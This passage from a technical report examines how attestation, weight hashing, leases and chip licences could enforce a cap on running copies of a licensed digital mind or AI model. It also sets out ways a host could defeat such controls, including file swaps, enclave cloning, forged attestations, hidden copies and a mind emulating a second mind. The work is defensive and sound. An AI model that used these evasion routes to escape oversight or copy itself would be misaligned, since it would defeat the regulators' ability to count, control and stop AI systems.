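To use such a log, the inspector needs the program as well as the interpreter. In the interpreter's control-flow graph, the code for any instruction can lead to the code for any other, because some program might need that order. If she checked the log only against this graph, she would accept every program. Like C-FLAT, *LO-FAT* depends on an ordinary hash to confirm which program is on the device. With an interpreter, that hash would have to cover p, which is the measurement she lacked. She could instead work out which sequences the licensed program permits and compare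 the log with them.

The comparison wouldn't cover instructions that didn't run or the program's constants, because neither leaves a trace. For example, "A 1, D" and "A 9, D" produce the same jumps but give 12 and 28.

### Why different weights can leave the same log

A file of neural-network weights consists almost entirely of constants. In a *dense* network, every weight takes part in every calculation. The main step multiplies a table of weights W, with m rows and n columns, by a list of inputs x:

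y_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + ... + W_in x_n, for each row i from 1 to m

The program does this with a loop over the rows and, inside it, a loop over the columns. The loops stop when they reach m and n, and no branch depends on a weight's value. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes 16,777,216 multiplications, whether it holds a licensed model's weights, an unlicensed model's weights, or random numbers.

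Two dense models of the same shape should therefore leave nearly the same branch log when they process the same amount of text. This is an inference from how the code is arranged, not an experimental result. If it is right, the log would be least useful in the most important case, where the host trains a licensed model further and runs the altered version on the same engine. WarpGuard's GPU launch records have the same weakness.

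The log does contain information about the network's shape, since a network with more layers runs more loops. An inspector might therefore detect that a host had replaced a small model with a large one. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) describes recovering the layers of an image-recognition network from its pattern of memory use, but also notes that different layers can produce the same measurements.

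In some networks the path does depend on the weights or the input:

- *Expert routing.* A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. *MoEcho* (2025) describes how an observer can use the choice of experts to infer what a user wrote and what the model answered. The choice depends on weights as well as text. If a model picks 2 of 8 experts, there are 28 possible choices at each layer for every piece of text, so two unrelated models would soon differ.
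- *Output length.* A language model writes one piece of text at a time until it produces an end marker. If one model's answer has 40 pieces and another's has 55, their logs will differ in length. But the same model may also give answers of different lengths to the same question.
- *Skipped calculations.* Some programs save time or hide information by leaving out part of the work. *Double Strike* (2026) examines one such program, meant to protect a network's weights, and finds that its branches reveal which pixels of an image it processed. The paper also describes a version without this dependence.

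To use the first of these, the inspector would have to know which experts the licensed model should have chosen, so she would need its weights and the user's text to run the model again. The model's developer could also make a modified version that keeps the routing weights and chooses the same experts much of the time.

Weights affect a machine in ways that a branch log does not record. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) reports recovering a network's weights from small microcontrollers by measuring side effects of the calculation. The method required physical access to the chip and some knowledge of the inputs or outputs. It is poorly suited to auditing a data centre, but it confirms that the information missing from a branch log is in the values being multiplied, not in the order of the steps.

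Whether a brain emulator's log varies with the mind it runs would depend on how the emulator updates neurons. An emulator that updates every neuron at every time step would resemble a dense network, and two minds with the same number of neurons and connections might leave the same log. One that updates a neuron only when a signal reaches it would take an execution path that depended on the particular mind and on what that mind was seeing and thinking, so the same mind file would leave different logs on Monday and Friday.

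## How can a mind file be tied to the attestation of the engine that runs it?

If neither the engine's hash nor its branches identify the mind, the inspector needs a hash of the mind file itself. Software that she already trusts has to compute this hash, because the host could hash the licensed file and run another. The hash also has to reach her in the same signed evidence as the engine's measurement.

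There are no digital minds to test this on, but several research groups have tried it with AI models, whose weight files raise the same problem.

### A server that hashes the weights as it loads them

The simplest arrangement adds a little code to the engine. In a confidential virtual machine, it works like this:

1. The hardware measures the virtual machine at launch. To be useful here, that measurement has to cover the engine, including the code that will hash the mind file.
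2. The engine copies the file from the disk into protected memory and hashes the copy.
3. The inspector sends a challenge. The engine hashes the challenge together with the file's hash and puts the result in the part of the attestation report reserved for the guest's own data.
4. The hardware signs the report.
5. The inspector checks the launch measurement against the approved engine, and the file's hash against the licensed mind.

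In step 2, the engine has to hash the copy in protected memory, because the host can't write there. If the engine hashed the file on the disk and then read the disk again to load it, the host could swap the file between the two reads, which is the TOCTOU gap again.

The inspector must still trust the hardware and the engine's code, and assume that nobody has taken over the guest since launch. An attacker inside the guest could put any hash in the report, including the licensed one.

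Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this method to show people that the AI model they are talking to has been through a particular safety test. Because the model's owner won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions, each checks the enclave's attestation and then sends its files encrypted with a key only the enclave can recover. The enclave hashes the weights, runs the test, and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log. When the owner later offers the model to users, another enclave fetches the statement, hashes the weights it receives, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement.

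An engine for the capped host could do the same with a list of licensed mind files. The inspector would then learn from the launch measurement that the engine refuses unlicensed files, and from the report which licensed file it had loaded.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. It produced only 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, against 202 for a GPU without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a processor without an enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. By these figures the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as five times with a GPU that supports confidential computing.

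Amazon provides both the enclave and the signature on the enclave's report. That works for a company that rents Amazon's machines, but it would be useless if Amazon were the capped host.

### Reference values for a file the inspector may not see

The inspector also needs to know which hash to expect. If the weights file is public, she could compute the hash herself. But a mind file would probably be private, and a company's weights may be secret. In those cases she would have to accept a hash from somebody who holds the file.

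A verifier who can't inspect a file learns from a matching hash only that something with that hash is running, and she has to take the owner's word for everything else. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a separate project with a very similar name, addresses this problem by giving the private file to an auditing program in an enclave. The program hashes the file, runs agreed checks on it, and produces a signed report containing the hash, the settings of the checks and the results. The verifier can examine the auditing program, which is public, but never sees the file.

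When the file is source code, a second enclave compiles it and signs a statement linking the source's hash to the hash of the compiled program. The verifier can then use the hashes to trace the running program back to the audited source. Weights don't need compiling, so the auditor would work on them directly. The prototype runs in an SGX enclave and has been tested only with a tool that looks for security flaws in Python code.

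An owner could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore advises those who rely on the results to specify the checks in advance. For a mind file, a licensing body might require a check, not yet invented, that the file matches the person or model named in the licence.

Schnabl and colleagues address the related problem that one model may exist as several files. Their prototype *quantises* the model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits into memory. The quantised file has a different hash from the original. An enclave performs the conversion and signs a statement linking the two hashes, so a verifier who has approved the original can recognise the smaller version as derived from it. The verifier still has to decide whether the two are similar enough. On a multiple-choice test, the 4-bit model in the enclave got 51.4% of the answers right,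 compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on the GPU.

### What it costs to hash a terabyte

Hashing a 1 TB file at 2 GB a second takes about 500 seconds. Extra processor cores don't help with a common hash function such as SHA-256, because each step needs the result of the previous one.

Existing systems can be slower than that. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) needed 58 to 65 seconds to hash models with 7 to 9 billion weights. If each weight takes two bytes, an 8-billion-weight model is 16 GB, so they hashed less than 0.3 GB a second. At that rate, a terabyte would take about an hour.

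A hash tree, like the Merkle tree described earlier for logs, lets several cores share the work. If the engine divides the file into about a million 1 MB pieces and hashes each one, combining the hashes in pairs produces a single *root hash* after 20 levels.

| Task, at 2 GB a second per core | One hash of the whole file | Hash tree |
|---|---|---|
| Hash everything with 1 core | 500 seconds | About 500 seconds |
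| Hash everything with 16 cores | 500 seconds | About 31 seconds |
| Check a single piece | 500 seconds | About 0.5 milliseconds, plus 20 short hashes |
| Find the new value after one piece changes | Up to 500 seconds | About 0.5 milliseconds, plus 20 short hashes |

The 31-second figure is for a disk that can supply 32 GB a second. At 7 GB a second, the engine would need about 143 seconds, however many cores it had.

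A tree also makes random checks possible. If somebody has altered 1% of the pieces, checking 459 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one altered piece, and the hashing takes about a quarter of a second. But if they have altered only one piece in a million, the same check will almost certainly miss it. The engine still has to hash the whole terabyte to be sure that nothing has changed.

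The root hash differs from the ordinary hash of the same file. The licensing body would have to publish the root hash and state the size of the pieces.

### A read-only volume with a measured root hash

Linux can use a hash tree to protect a whole disk volume, through a feature called dm-verity. The work moves from loading time to an earlier date:

1. The licensing body puts the mind file on a volume, computes a tree over blocks of 4 kilobytes, and publishes the root hash.
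2. The host starts a virtual machine with this root hash among the kernel's options. As described earlier, those options go into the launch digest on some SEV-SNP machines and usually into a runtime register on TDX.
3. Each time the guest's kernel reads a block from the disk, it hashes the block and checks the result against the tree. If the block has changed, the read fails.

The engine can start without hashing the entire file first. For a terabyte, the tree takes up about 8 GB.

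The inspector has to trust the guest's kernel to carry out the checks. She also needs to know that the engine loads the mind only from this volume, though she doesn't need it to report which file it loaded. If the engine could also accept a mind file over the network, the host could leave the licensed file untouched on its volume and run a different one.

Putting the root hash among the kernel's options gives the same engine a different launch digest for every mind. Confidential containers avoid a similar problem, as Imamura explains. At launch, the host writes the hash of a policy file into a separate field of the attestation report. Software inside the guest checks the policy against that hash, then starts only the containers that the policy allows. The same field could hold the root hash of a mind's volume. The inspector would then need one reference value for the engine and another for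 the mind.

### Signing each output with the weights' hash

These methods provide evidence about a machine, but a person who receives a reply may want evidence about that reply. Duddu and He's system provides it for people who want to ask a language model about each other's private data, such as a doctor's question about a patient record that she isn't allowed to read. The model runs in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Software inside the virtual machine produces three signed values, each of which also includes a challenge:

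model = Sign(H(weights))

input = Sign(H(data))

result = Sign(H(instructions, input, model, output))

The instructions are the operator's standing orders to the model. Because the result includes the two earlier signed values, nobody can attach it to another model or input without invalidating the signature. The user has her question and the reply, so she can recompute their hashes. The private data appear only as a hash.

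The software hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the hash for every reply, which keeps the overhead low. When the hardware signed the evidence for questions about a single document, measurement and attestation added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. A signing key created inside the virtual machine, which the hardware has to certify only once, reduced this to between 0.003% and 0.005%.

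Duddu and He also use a hash tree, but over the users' outputs rather than the weights, so one hardware signature on the root can cover a whole group of users. If the group is A, B, C and D, user C receives the hash of D's result and the combined hash for A and B. She can compute the root from these and her own result, without seeing anyone else's conversation.

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, extend this to AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails. KNOX is meant for the supervised testing environments that the EU's AI Act requires. For every use of a model, it signs a hash of the weights, the input and the output, along with evidence from the GPU. A monitor in the same virtual machine compares each action with an approved plan and records whether it allowed the action. The records form a chain:

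c_i = H(c_(i−1) || i || m_i)

where m_i is the hash of record i. As with a TPM register, removing or reordering a record changes the final value. A single hardware signature on that value covers the whole run. Creating the signature took 3 to 5 milliseconds, and the total overhead stayed below 1% in every test.

KNOX is designed to resist malicious instructions planted in web pages and emails, and tampering by the host from outside the virtual machine. An attacker who took over the guest could still sign false records. Duddu and colleagues note that the hardware's report doesn't directly show whether the guest enabled the filters that stop a program from making forbidden requests to the kernel. They suggest recording the filters in a TDX runtime register.

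A hash of the weights doesn't cover everything that affects a reply. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a signed record for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. The record covers the scoring rules and the prompt template as well as the model, because the same weights could give a different score under different rules. It also includes two hashes of the application, one from before the agency's software removes hidden text and one from after, so an auditor can check what the model received. A record for a digital mind would also need to include the engine's settings. Otherwise the host could run the licensed file at a tenth of its normal speed, or with its senses disconnected, and the signatures would look the same.

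A signature on an output helps only if someone outside receives the output. If the host ran a mind that never communicated with anyone, a user would have nothing to check.

### From the hashed file to the GPU's memory

KNOX and the system by Duddu and He both hash the weights once and include that hash in every later signature. If the weights in memory change afterwards, the signatures still contain the old hash, just as an attestation report made 100 hours after launch still contains the launch digest.

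On a machine with a GPU, the engine hashes the file, then sends the weights to the GPU through an encrypted connection and may convert them on the way. For example, it might quantise them, rearrange them to suit the GPU, or divide them among eight GPUs. The bytes in the GPU's memory can therefore differ from those in the file even if nobody has tampered with the machine. If they do, a hash of that memory wouldn't match the licensed file's hash, so the inspector would need a second reference value or a signed record of the conversion.

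The weights then stay in GPU memory for days or weeks while the engine launches one GPU program after another. A faulty or malicious program could overwrite the weights. The GPU's attestation report, which covers firmware and settings, wouldn't reveal this.

The GPU might also compute with weights other than those the engine hashed. Duddu and He used a GPU with 94 GB of memory, so a 16 GB model leaves room for several others. An attacker who controlled the engine could leave the licensed weights intact and run another model beside them.

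An engine could hash the GPU's memory again every hour, which would detect accidental damage and some attacks. It wouldn't defeat an attacker inside the guest, because the guest launches the program that computes the hash and reports the result. The inspector's best evidence may be the engine's source code. She could check that it loads the weights once, calculates only with those weights and never writes to them, then rely on the launch measurement to show that this code is running.

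### Checking layers while the model runs

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, inspect parts of a model again during use. They want to help makers of phones and similar devices stop resellers from replacing the built-in language model. The model runs in the device's ordinary memory, and a protected virtual machine on the same Arm processor checks it:

1. Before the device goes on sale, its maker adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer of the model carries a secret *watermark*, about 20 bits long on average. To read the watermark, the checker gives the layer a stored input and multiplies the layer's output by a secret table of numbers.
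2. After every 100 tokens, the protected virtual machine chooses a few layers at random.
3. The device copies those layers into protected memory, and the virtual machine reads their watermarks.
4. If any bit is wrong, the virtual machine resets the device.

If the model has L layers, an attacker has altered t of them, and each round checks k layers, the chance of escaping r rounds is

P(escape) = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]^r

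where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from L. In one of the paper's examples, the model has 36 layers, the attacker has altered 4, and each round checks 4. The attacker escapes one round with probability 61%, but escapes ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, with probability of only 0.7%. If the attacker alters a single layer, the chance of escaping ten rounds is 31%, and it takes 40 rounds to bring it below 1%.

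The checks increased the time per token by 8% to 9% on average. Running the whole model in protected memory took five to seven times as long as running it normally. When the researchers retrained four layers of an 8-billion-weight model, all four layers failed the check.

In its present form, AttestLLM wouldn't work against the capped host. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operating system is trustworthy and rely on the hypervisor to confirm that the layers under inspection are the ones running, but the host controls both. The watermark is also a looser test than a hash, since an altered layer passes if it still produces the right 20 or so bits. Hashing each copied layer would detect any change, and wouldn't require altering a mind to mark it.

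The table compares how the four methods would respond to different kinds of cheating, assuming the engine and the checking software were honest at the start.

| What happens | Hash at loading | Read-only volume | Signed outputs | Layer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host supplies the wrong mind file | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A faulty program changes the weights in memory | Missed | Missed | Missed if the software reuses the first hash | Detected if a check includes an affected layer |
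| The host sends a user a reply from another model | Missed | Missed | Detected if the user demands a signature | Missed |
| The host alters a question before the engine receives it | Missed | Missed | Detected by the person who sent it | Missed |

### Running the model again to check its outputs

A verifier who has the weights can test a reply without trusting the host's hardware. She runs the licensed model on the same input and checks whether it could have produced that reply.

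The verifier can't expect an identical output, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same 4-bit model on three set-ups without a GPU, and it scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on the same test. They attribute the differences to this randomness. If the host records the random numbers, the verifier can reuse them.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on its type or how many requests it is handling. The differences are usually tiny, but they can occasionally change which token the model chooses, and every later token may then differ.

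The verifier can reduce this problem by giving the model the input and the finished reply together. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token at every position, and she checks whether the actual token was plausible. She can do this for the whole reply in one pass, which is much faster than generating it one token at a time.

Longer replies provide better evidence. Suppose that, on average, one in every 50 tokens from an unlicensed model is a token the licensed model would almost never choose. A 200-token reply then has a 98% chance of containing at least one such token, but a 10-token reply has only an 18% chance. If someone trained the licensed model slightly further, the resulting model might choose such tokens much less often. The verifier also has to tolerate small rounding differences, so a lightly altered model could pass.

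This method requires the verifier to use computing power and hold a copy of the weights. She could avoid holding a copy by having a second enclave repeat the calculation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running their audits on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to trust. But secret weights leak if any one of those systems fails.

A mathematical proof that the model produced the output would avoid the copy and the second run. Bicakci thinks such proofs require too much computation for language models with tens of billions of weights. Recomputing a digital mind's output would also mean running another copy of that mind.

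### A mind that learns

All the methods so far assume the weights stay the same after loading. Schnabl and colleagues go further and start a new enclave for each user's session, with empty memory and no permanent storage. This prevents one user's conversation from leaking into another's. A digital mind in such an enclave would forget each session when it ended.

If a mind learns, its state changes legitimately, and nobody can publish a reference value for next week's state. The inspector can instead attest to where the mind started and how it is allowed to change. Let s_t be the mind's state at step t and x_t be everything that reaches it during that step. Then

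s_(t+1) = f(s_t, x_t)

where f is the *update rule*, which the engine carries out. The first state, s_0, is the licensed mind file, and its hash has a reference value. The code for f is part of the engine, so the launch measurement can cover it.

The state has to include everything that affects later behaviour, such as short-term activity and long-term memories. The input has to include random numbers and any changes an administrator makes. A language model with fixed weights is a simple example of a system with such state, because the conversation so far affects its next reply. KNOX covers this by hashing the conversation as part of the input.

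Schnabl and colleagues' signed conversion is also an example of one step. It applies a known program to a file with a known hash and signs the hash of the result. A learning mind would need a long series of such steps, and the inspector could either repeat them or trust the engine to carry them out.

### Trusting the engine to record each change

Suppose the engine records the mind's state once a day:

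1. On Monday morning, it loads s_0 and checks the hash against the licence.
2. During the day, it adds every input to a running hash.
3. In the evening, it hashes the new state and signs a record containing the old state's hash, the inputs' hash and the new state's hash.
4. On Tuesday morning, it loads a state only if the hash matches Monday's record.

By Friday the inspector has a series of signed records leading back to s_0. She needs only a few hundred bytes for each day, and she doesn't see the mind's memories or experiences.

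Hashing accounts for most of the overhead. If the engine has to pause the mind for the 500 seconds it takes to hash a 1 TB state, a daily record takes up 0.6% of the day and hourly records take up 14%. A hash tree can reduce this because the engine only has to hash the pieces that have changed, but how much it helps depends on where the changes are. Suppose learning alters 500,000 connections scattered at random through the file. If the file is divided into a million 1 MB pieces, about 39% of them would contain a change, and the engine would have to hash 390 GB. With 4 KB pieces, it would have to hash only about 2 GB, but it would also have to maintain about 8 GB of hashes.

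The inspector has to trust the engine at every step. If an attacker controls the engine for ten minutes on Wednesday and changes the mind, the engine may work correctly afterwards and still sign records for the altered mind. The host can remove such damage from an ordinary program by restarting it from a clean file, but restarting a mind from Tuesday's state would also erase everything it had legitimately learned since.

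The host could deliberately load Tuesday's state on Friday and present it as the latest, because Tuesday's record is genuine. To prevent this, the engine needs a counter that the host can't turn back, or it must ask the inspector for the most recent record before it starts.

Even an unbroken series of records proves only that the current mind developed from the licensed one under the approved rule. If the rule allows unlimited retraining, the host could feed a licensed model enough data to turn it into something very different. The inspector would have to examine f for limits on how much and how quickly a mind can change, and the law would have to specify when a changed mind needs a new licence.

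### Replaying the inputs

The alternative is to replay the inputs, as DIALED does for small programs. The host stores every input, and the inspector reruns the update rule from s_0. If the final state has the same hash as the host's, the inspector knows that the inputs and the rule account for every change, even if someone tampered with the original engine.

Storing a mind's inputs could take fewer resources than rerunning the mind on them. If a mind receives 1 MB of sensory data a second, its inputs amount to 86 GB a day, or about 32 TB a year. Repeating a year of the mind's life takes as much computation as the original year. With a state saved each morning, 365 machines could repeat one day each and finish in a day, but full copies of those states would take another 365 TB.

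The replay also has to match the original run bit for bit. A verifier checking a language model's reply can tolerate small rounding differences at each token. In a learning mind, each state affects the next, so a difference in the first second may grow until the original and the replay remember different things. The engine would have to fix the order of every calculation and record exactly when each input arrived, which would probably make it slower.

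Replaying a few randomly chosen days is unlikely to catch a single change. If the attacker altered the mind on one day of the year, an inspector who replayed 5 of the 365 days would have a 1.4% chance of including that day, and would have to replay 362 days to have a 99% chance. As with DIALED, whoever ran the replay would also see the mind's private experiences.

The two approaches work better together. The inspector could rely on the engine's signed records from day to day, while the host kept the inputs and saved states in encrypted storage. If the version of the engine used in March later turned out to have a serious flaw, the inspector could have an enclave replay those 31 days. If every replayed state matched, she could keep accepting the records from April on, provided that later versions of the engine were sound. If the state for 12 March didn't match, every later state would descend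 from one she couldn't account for, and the replay wouldn't give her a way to repair the mind without removing what it had learned since.

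## What could a host prove under a cap on running copies?

Suppose the host's licence allows three running copies of one mind, all on machines that can produce attestation reports. The host is complying only if six claims are true:

1. The approved engine started on each machine.
2. The engine is still unaltered.
3. It is running the licensed mind file.
4. The machine isn't running a second mind file or an extra copy.
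5. Each copy stopped if the inspector told it to.
6. No machine outside the scheme is running another copy.

The table shows how far each kind of evidence supports these claims. A bound file digest is a hash of the mind file that the hardware signs along with the engine's measurement. Since nobody has tried the mechanisms on a digital mind, the entries are inferences from how they work.

| Claim | Launch measurement | Load-time log | Control-flow attestation | Bound file digest | Main assumption |
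|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved engine started | Yes, if the image contains the engine | Yes | Only with a hash of the code | No | Nobody has stolen the signing key |
| Engine unaltered | Only if nothing can change it after launch | Shows new files, not changes in memory | Shows illegal jumps, not altered data | No | No attacker controls the guest's kernel |
| Licensed mind file | Only if the image fixes the file's hash | Only if the policy covers the file | No | Yes, at loading | The engine runs the same bytes it hashed |
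| No second file or extra copy | Only if the measured code prevents it | No, repeated starts can share one entry | Partly, if the log covers every program | No, every copy has the same digest | The evidence covers all software on the machine |
| Stopped when told | No | No | Partly, by showing that the stopping code ran | No | The host can't restart the copy unnoticed |
| No copies elsewhere | No | No | No | No | Evidence must come from outside the scheme |

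### Counting and stopping copies

Launch measurements don't show how many copies of a program are running, even on one machine. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) explains that an operating system can start as many SGX enclaves from the same program as the machine has room for. They all have the same launch measurement (MRENCLAVE), and Intel acknowledges that it has no mechanism for telling them apart.

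The clones can also share secrets. SGX lets an enclave *seal* data, that is, encrypt it for storage with a key that depends on the processor and the enclave's identity. If the inspector sent a decryption key to one enclave and that enclave sealed it to disk, every clone on the machine could read it. Briongos and colleagues analysed 72 SGX applications and found 14 that an attacker could exploit by cloning. Three of the 14 used a counter that only goes up, which can reveal that old data has been restored but not that a second enclave is running.

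*No Forking Way* (2023) describes CloneBuster, which lets an enclave detect clones of itself. Each enclave keeps filling one part of the processor's cache (its fast memory), and its clones use the same part. If an enclave's data keep disappearing from the cache, a clone is probably running. But this works only within one machine, so three enclaves on three servers couldn't detect a fourth copy on another server.

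Stopping a copy is difficult because the host controls the network and can block the inspector's order. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose enclosing AI chips in tamper-proof cases with a second processor that checks how each chip is used. They point out that even with this hardware, the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. The chip stops unless it receives a new licence, so the host can't keep it running by blocking messages.

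### An engine that runs on a lease

If the engine itself enforces the cap, the inspector can skip most of the tracing. The design sketched here combines parts of published systems, but nobody appears to have built the whole of it. A licensing body encrypts the mind file and keeps the key on its own server. The server also manages three *leases*, each a one-minute permission to run.

1. The host starts a small confidential virtual machine. Its measured image contains the engine and the licensed file's hash.
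2. The engine creates a random instance number and a new pair of encryption keys. It puts a hash of the number and the public key in its attestation report, along with the server's challenge.
3. The server checks the report. If a lease is free, the server assigns it to this instance and sends the file's decryption key, encrypted so that only this instance can read it.
4. The engine decrypts the file in protected memory, checks its hash and runs it. The engine has no code for running any other file, and it never writes the decryption key to disk.
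5. The engine asks for a renewal every 20 seconds. If the lease runs out, it stops the mind, saves the mind's state in encrypted form and erases the key.

A mind that learns would resume from its latest recorded state instead of the original file, so the engine would also have to check the signed chain of states.

The closest published system is the Last-Level Defense (LLD), which Fernandez, Brito and colleagues built for SGX and describe in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023). Each program must renew a lease that typically lasts a few seconds, and at most one instance can hold the lease at a time. Fernandez and colleagues explain that the lease has to expire because a server that only checked whether the old instance was still running couldn't tell a crashed instance from one whose messages the host was delaying.

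Since clocks disagree slightly, the server can't reassign a lease the moment it ends. LLD waits until

end of lease + 2ε + P

where ε is the largest possible error in any clock and P is the longest time between an instance's checks of its lease. If ε is half a second and P is one second, the server waits two seconds. With one-minute leases, a copy could therefore run for up to 62 seconds after its last renewal. For a mind running at a hundred times human speed, that is about 1 hour and 43 minutes.

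LLD protects services such as databases, where a clone does no harm if it can't send anything out. It therefore checks the lease before any request to the operating system that might send data out. Under a cap on running copies, a clone breaks the cap just by computing, so the engine also has to stop calculating. The host might pause the virtual machine's processor while the GPU finishes the work it already has. To limit this, the engine could give the GPU only a fraction of a second of work at a time.

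The engine also needs a clock that the host can't slow down. Fernandez and colleagues treat the design of their clock as out of scope. *T-Lease* (2021) describes a timer for SGX enclaves that measures how long a sequence of instructions takes and stops the program if the time falls outside the range the processor allows.

In tests, LLD's full protection added less than 12% to the overhead of a MariaDB database. A smaller replicated database lost 43% to 49% of its performance, mainly because each write had to update a slow hardware counter. An engine that contacts the server only to renew its lease should lose much less. But as under the strict version of TRACES, the licensed minds would stop if the network or the server failed, here within a minute.

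### What the inspector has to check

With this design, the inspector spends her time reading the engine's code instead of observing what it does. She has to be confident that, whatever mind file and inputs it receives, the engine:

- runs only a file or state that the licence covers;
- starts no more than one mind for each lease;
- keeps the decryption key and the mind's unencrypted state inside protected memory;
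- stops when the lease expires.

One review can cover all three machines while they run that version, because the launch digest identifies the code she reviewed. But a mistake in the code would also affect all three, and the host could exploit it without changing the digest. A separate enclave that checks the engine's execution path, as in HPCCFA or the earlier *GuaranTEE* (2022), might catch some of those exploits.

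The lease also controls only the licensed file. The host could start another virtual machine beside the engine and run a different mind from an unencrypted file without a lease. To prevent that, the restriction would have to apply to the whole machine or to its chips.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a licence for individual AI chips. A regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and a number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, rejects any licence number that isn't higher than the last one it used, and counts down the cycles as it works. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts until it gets another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about 7.7 days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. A host could save up licences to keep a chip running longer, so Petrie suggests that regulators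 demand evidence that the host has used its old licences before they issue more.

This licence switches a chip on or off regardless of what the chip computes, so the host could use it to run an unlicensed mind. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a licence that also names a model and a time window. Under the cap, the host's chip would have to accept work only from an approved engine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, lists hardware-enforced licensing among those that still need research.

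Whoever holds the key that signs renewals can stop all three minds by not signing. *Resourced Authority* locates the authority to govern in this key. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which makes it harder for one regulator to issue a false licence but also lets any required signatory block a renewal.

### Several minds in one engine

The law caps the number of running minds, but the server counts engines, and one engine can run several minds by reading a mind file once and keeping a separate changing state in memory for each. An inference server similarly uses one copy of the weights to answer a batch of users. If a language model takes up 16 GB and each conversation needs another 1 GB, a GPU with 94 GB of memory can hold 78 conversations. The launch digest, the file's hash and the lease would be the same whether the GPU held one conversation or 78.

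The licensing body could attach a lease to each running state instead of to the engine. The approved engine would have a single function that creates running states, and that function would require a separate lease for each one. The inspector would then have to confirm that no other part of the code could create or copy a state. She would also have to confirm that the host couldn't alternate between two versions of the mind on one lease by saving one state and restoring an older one.

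The correct count depends on what the law means by a copy. The 78 conversations use the same weights but share no recent experience, and the inspector can't tell from the engine's code whether that makes them one mind or 78.

### A licensed mind that runs an emulator

A mind that can write programs might write its own engine and run a second mind on it. Or the host might supply that engine and the second mind's file as part of the licensed mind's work. In either case, the approved engine would still be running one licensed file and one state under a valid lease, and it would process the second mind as part of the first one's input and activity.

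The engine could at least slow this down. If it lets the licensed mind receive only 1 MB of data a second, a 1 TB mind file would take 11.6 days to arrive. The inner mind would also have to share the computing power the engine gives the outer one. If the emulation is a thousand times less efficient than the engine, and the outer mind has only enough power to run at human speed, the inner mind would need at least 17 minutes to experience one second.

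These limits do little if the licensed mind can use an ordinary computer, which could run the inner engine at full speed. The inspector could require the mind to connect only to computers under the same scheme, but that would keep it from doing many kinds of work.

Petrie and colleagues describe a related limit of their proposal. Their guarded chips can't detect where inputs come from or what happens to outputs outside the scheme, so a developer could secretly join several permitted models into a larger system. They suggest requiring a verified connection to a human user, so that nobody can pass off one model's output as a person's message. That requirement wouldn't suit a mind whose job is to work with other software.

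The law would also have to say when a person whom one mind imagines in great detail becomes a second mind.

### Copies on other hardware

A server that nobody knows about sends no report, so the inspector can't tell whether it exists. More detailed evidence from the three licensed machines doesn't help the inspector find out.

Encrypting the mind file helps if no unencrypted copy exists. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes encrypting the key to a model's weights so that only one attested device can recover it, but does not test the design. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices also keep logs of where they send data, so that the owner could show that a model's weights had only ever gone to a particular set of devices. Neither method can recall a copy that a scanning clinic or a former employee kept from before the scheme began.

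With a stolen signing key like those extracted in the TEE.fail attack, the host could forge an attestation report and pretend to be an approved engine, and the server would send it the decryption key. Refusing to renew the lease afterwards would not stop the host, which could run the decrypted file on any machine. Fernandez and colleagues assume that nobody can break the enclave hardware.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, try to make such forgeries harder by tying a confidential virtual machine to a known data centre. The virtual machine combines its own report with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, and the verifier checks that both describe the same machine. The verifier has to trust the provider to protect its hardware, on the grounds that cheating would damage the provider's reputation. The design would therefore suit a host that rents its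 machines, but if the host owned the data centre, the verifier would have to trust the same party it was checking.

For machines the inspector knows about, Petrie and colleagues propose *compute accounting*, in which the owner accounts for everything the chips did. Suppose the host has 100 guarded chips and each copy of the mind needs eight. In a 30-day month the chips can supply 72,000 chip-hours, and the three licensed copies use 17,280 of them. If verified records show 50,000 chip-hours of other permitted work and 4,720 of idleness, every chip-hour is accounted for and a fourth copy could not have run on these chips. If 5,760 chip-hours were missing from the records, a fourth copy could have run all month.

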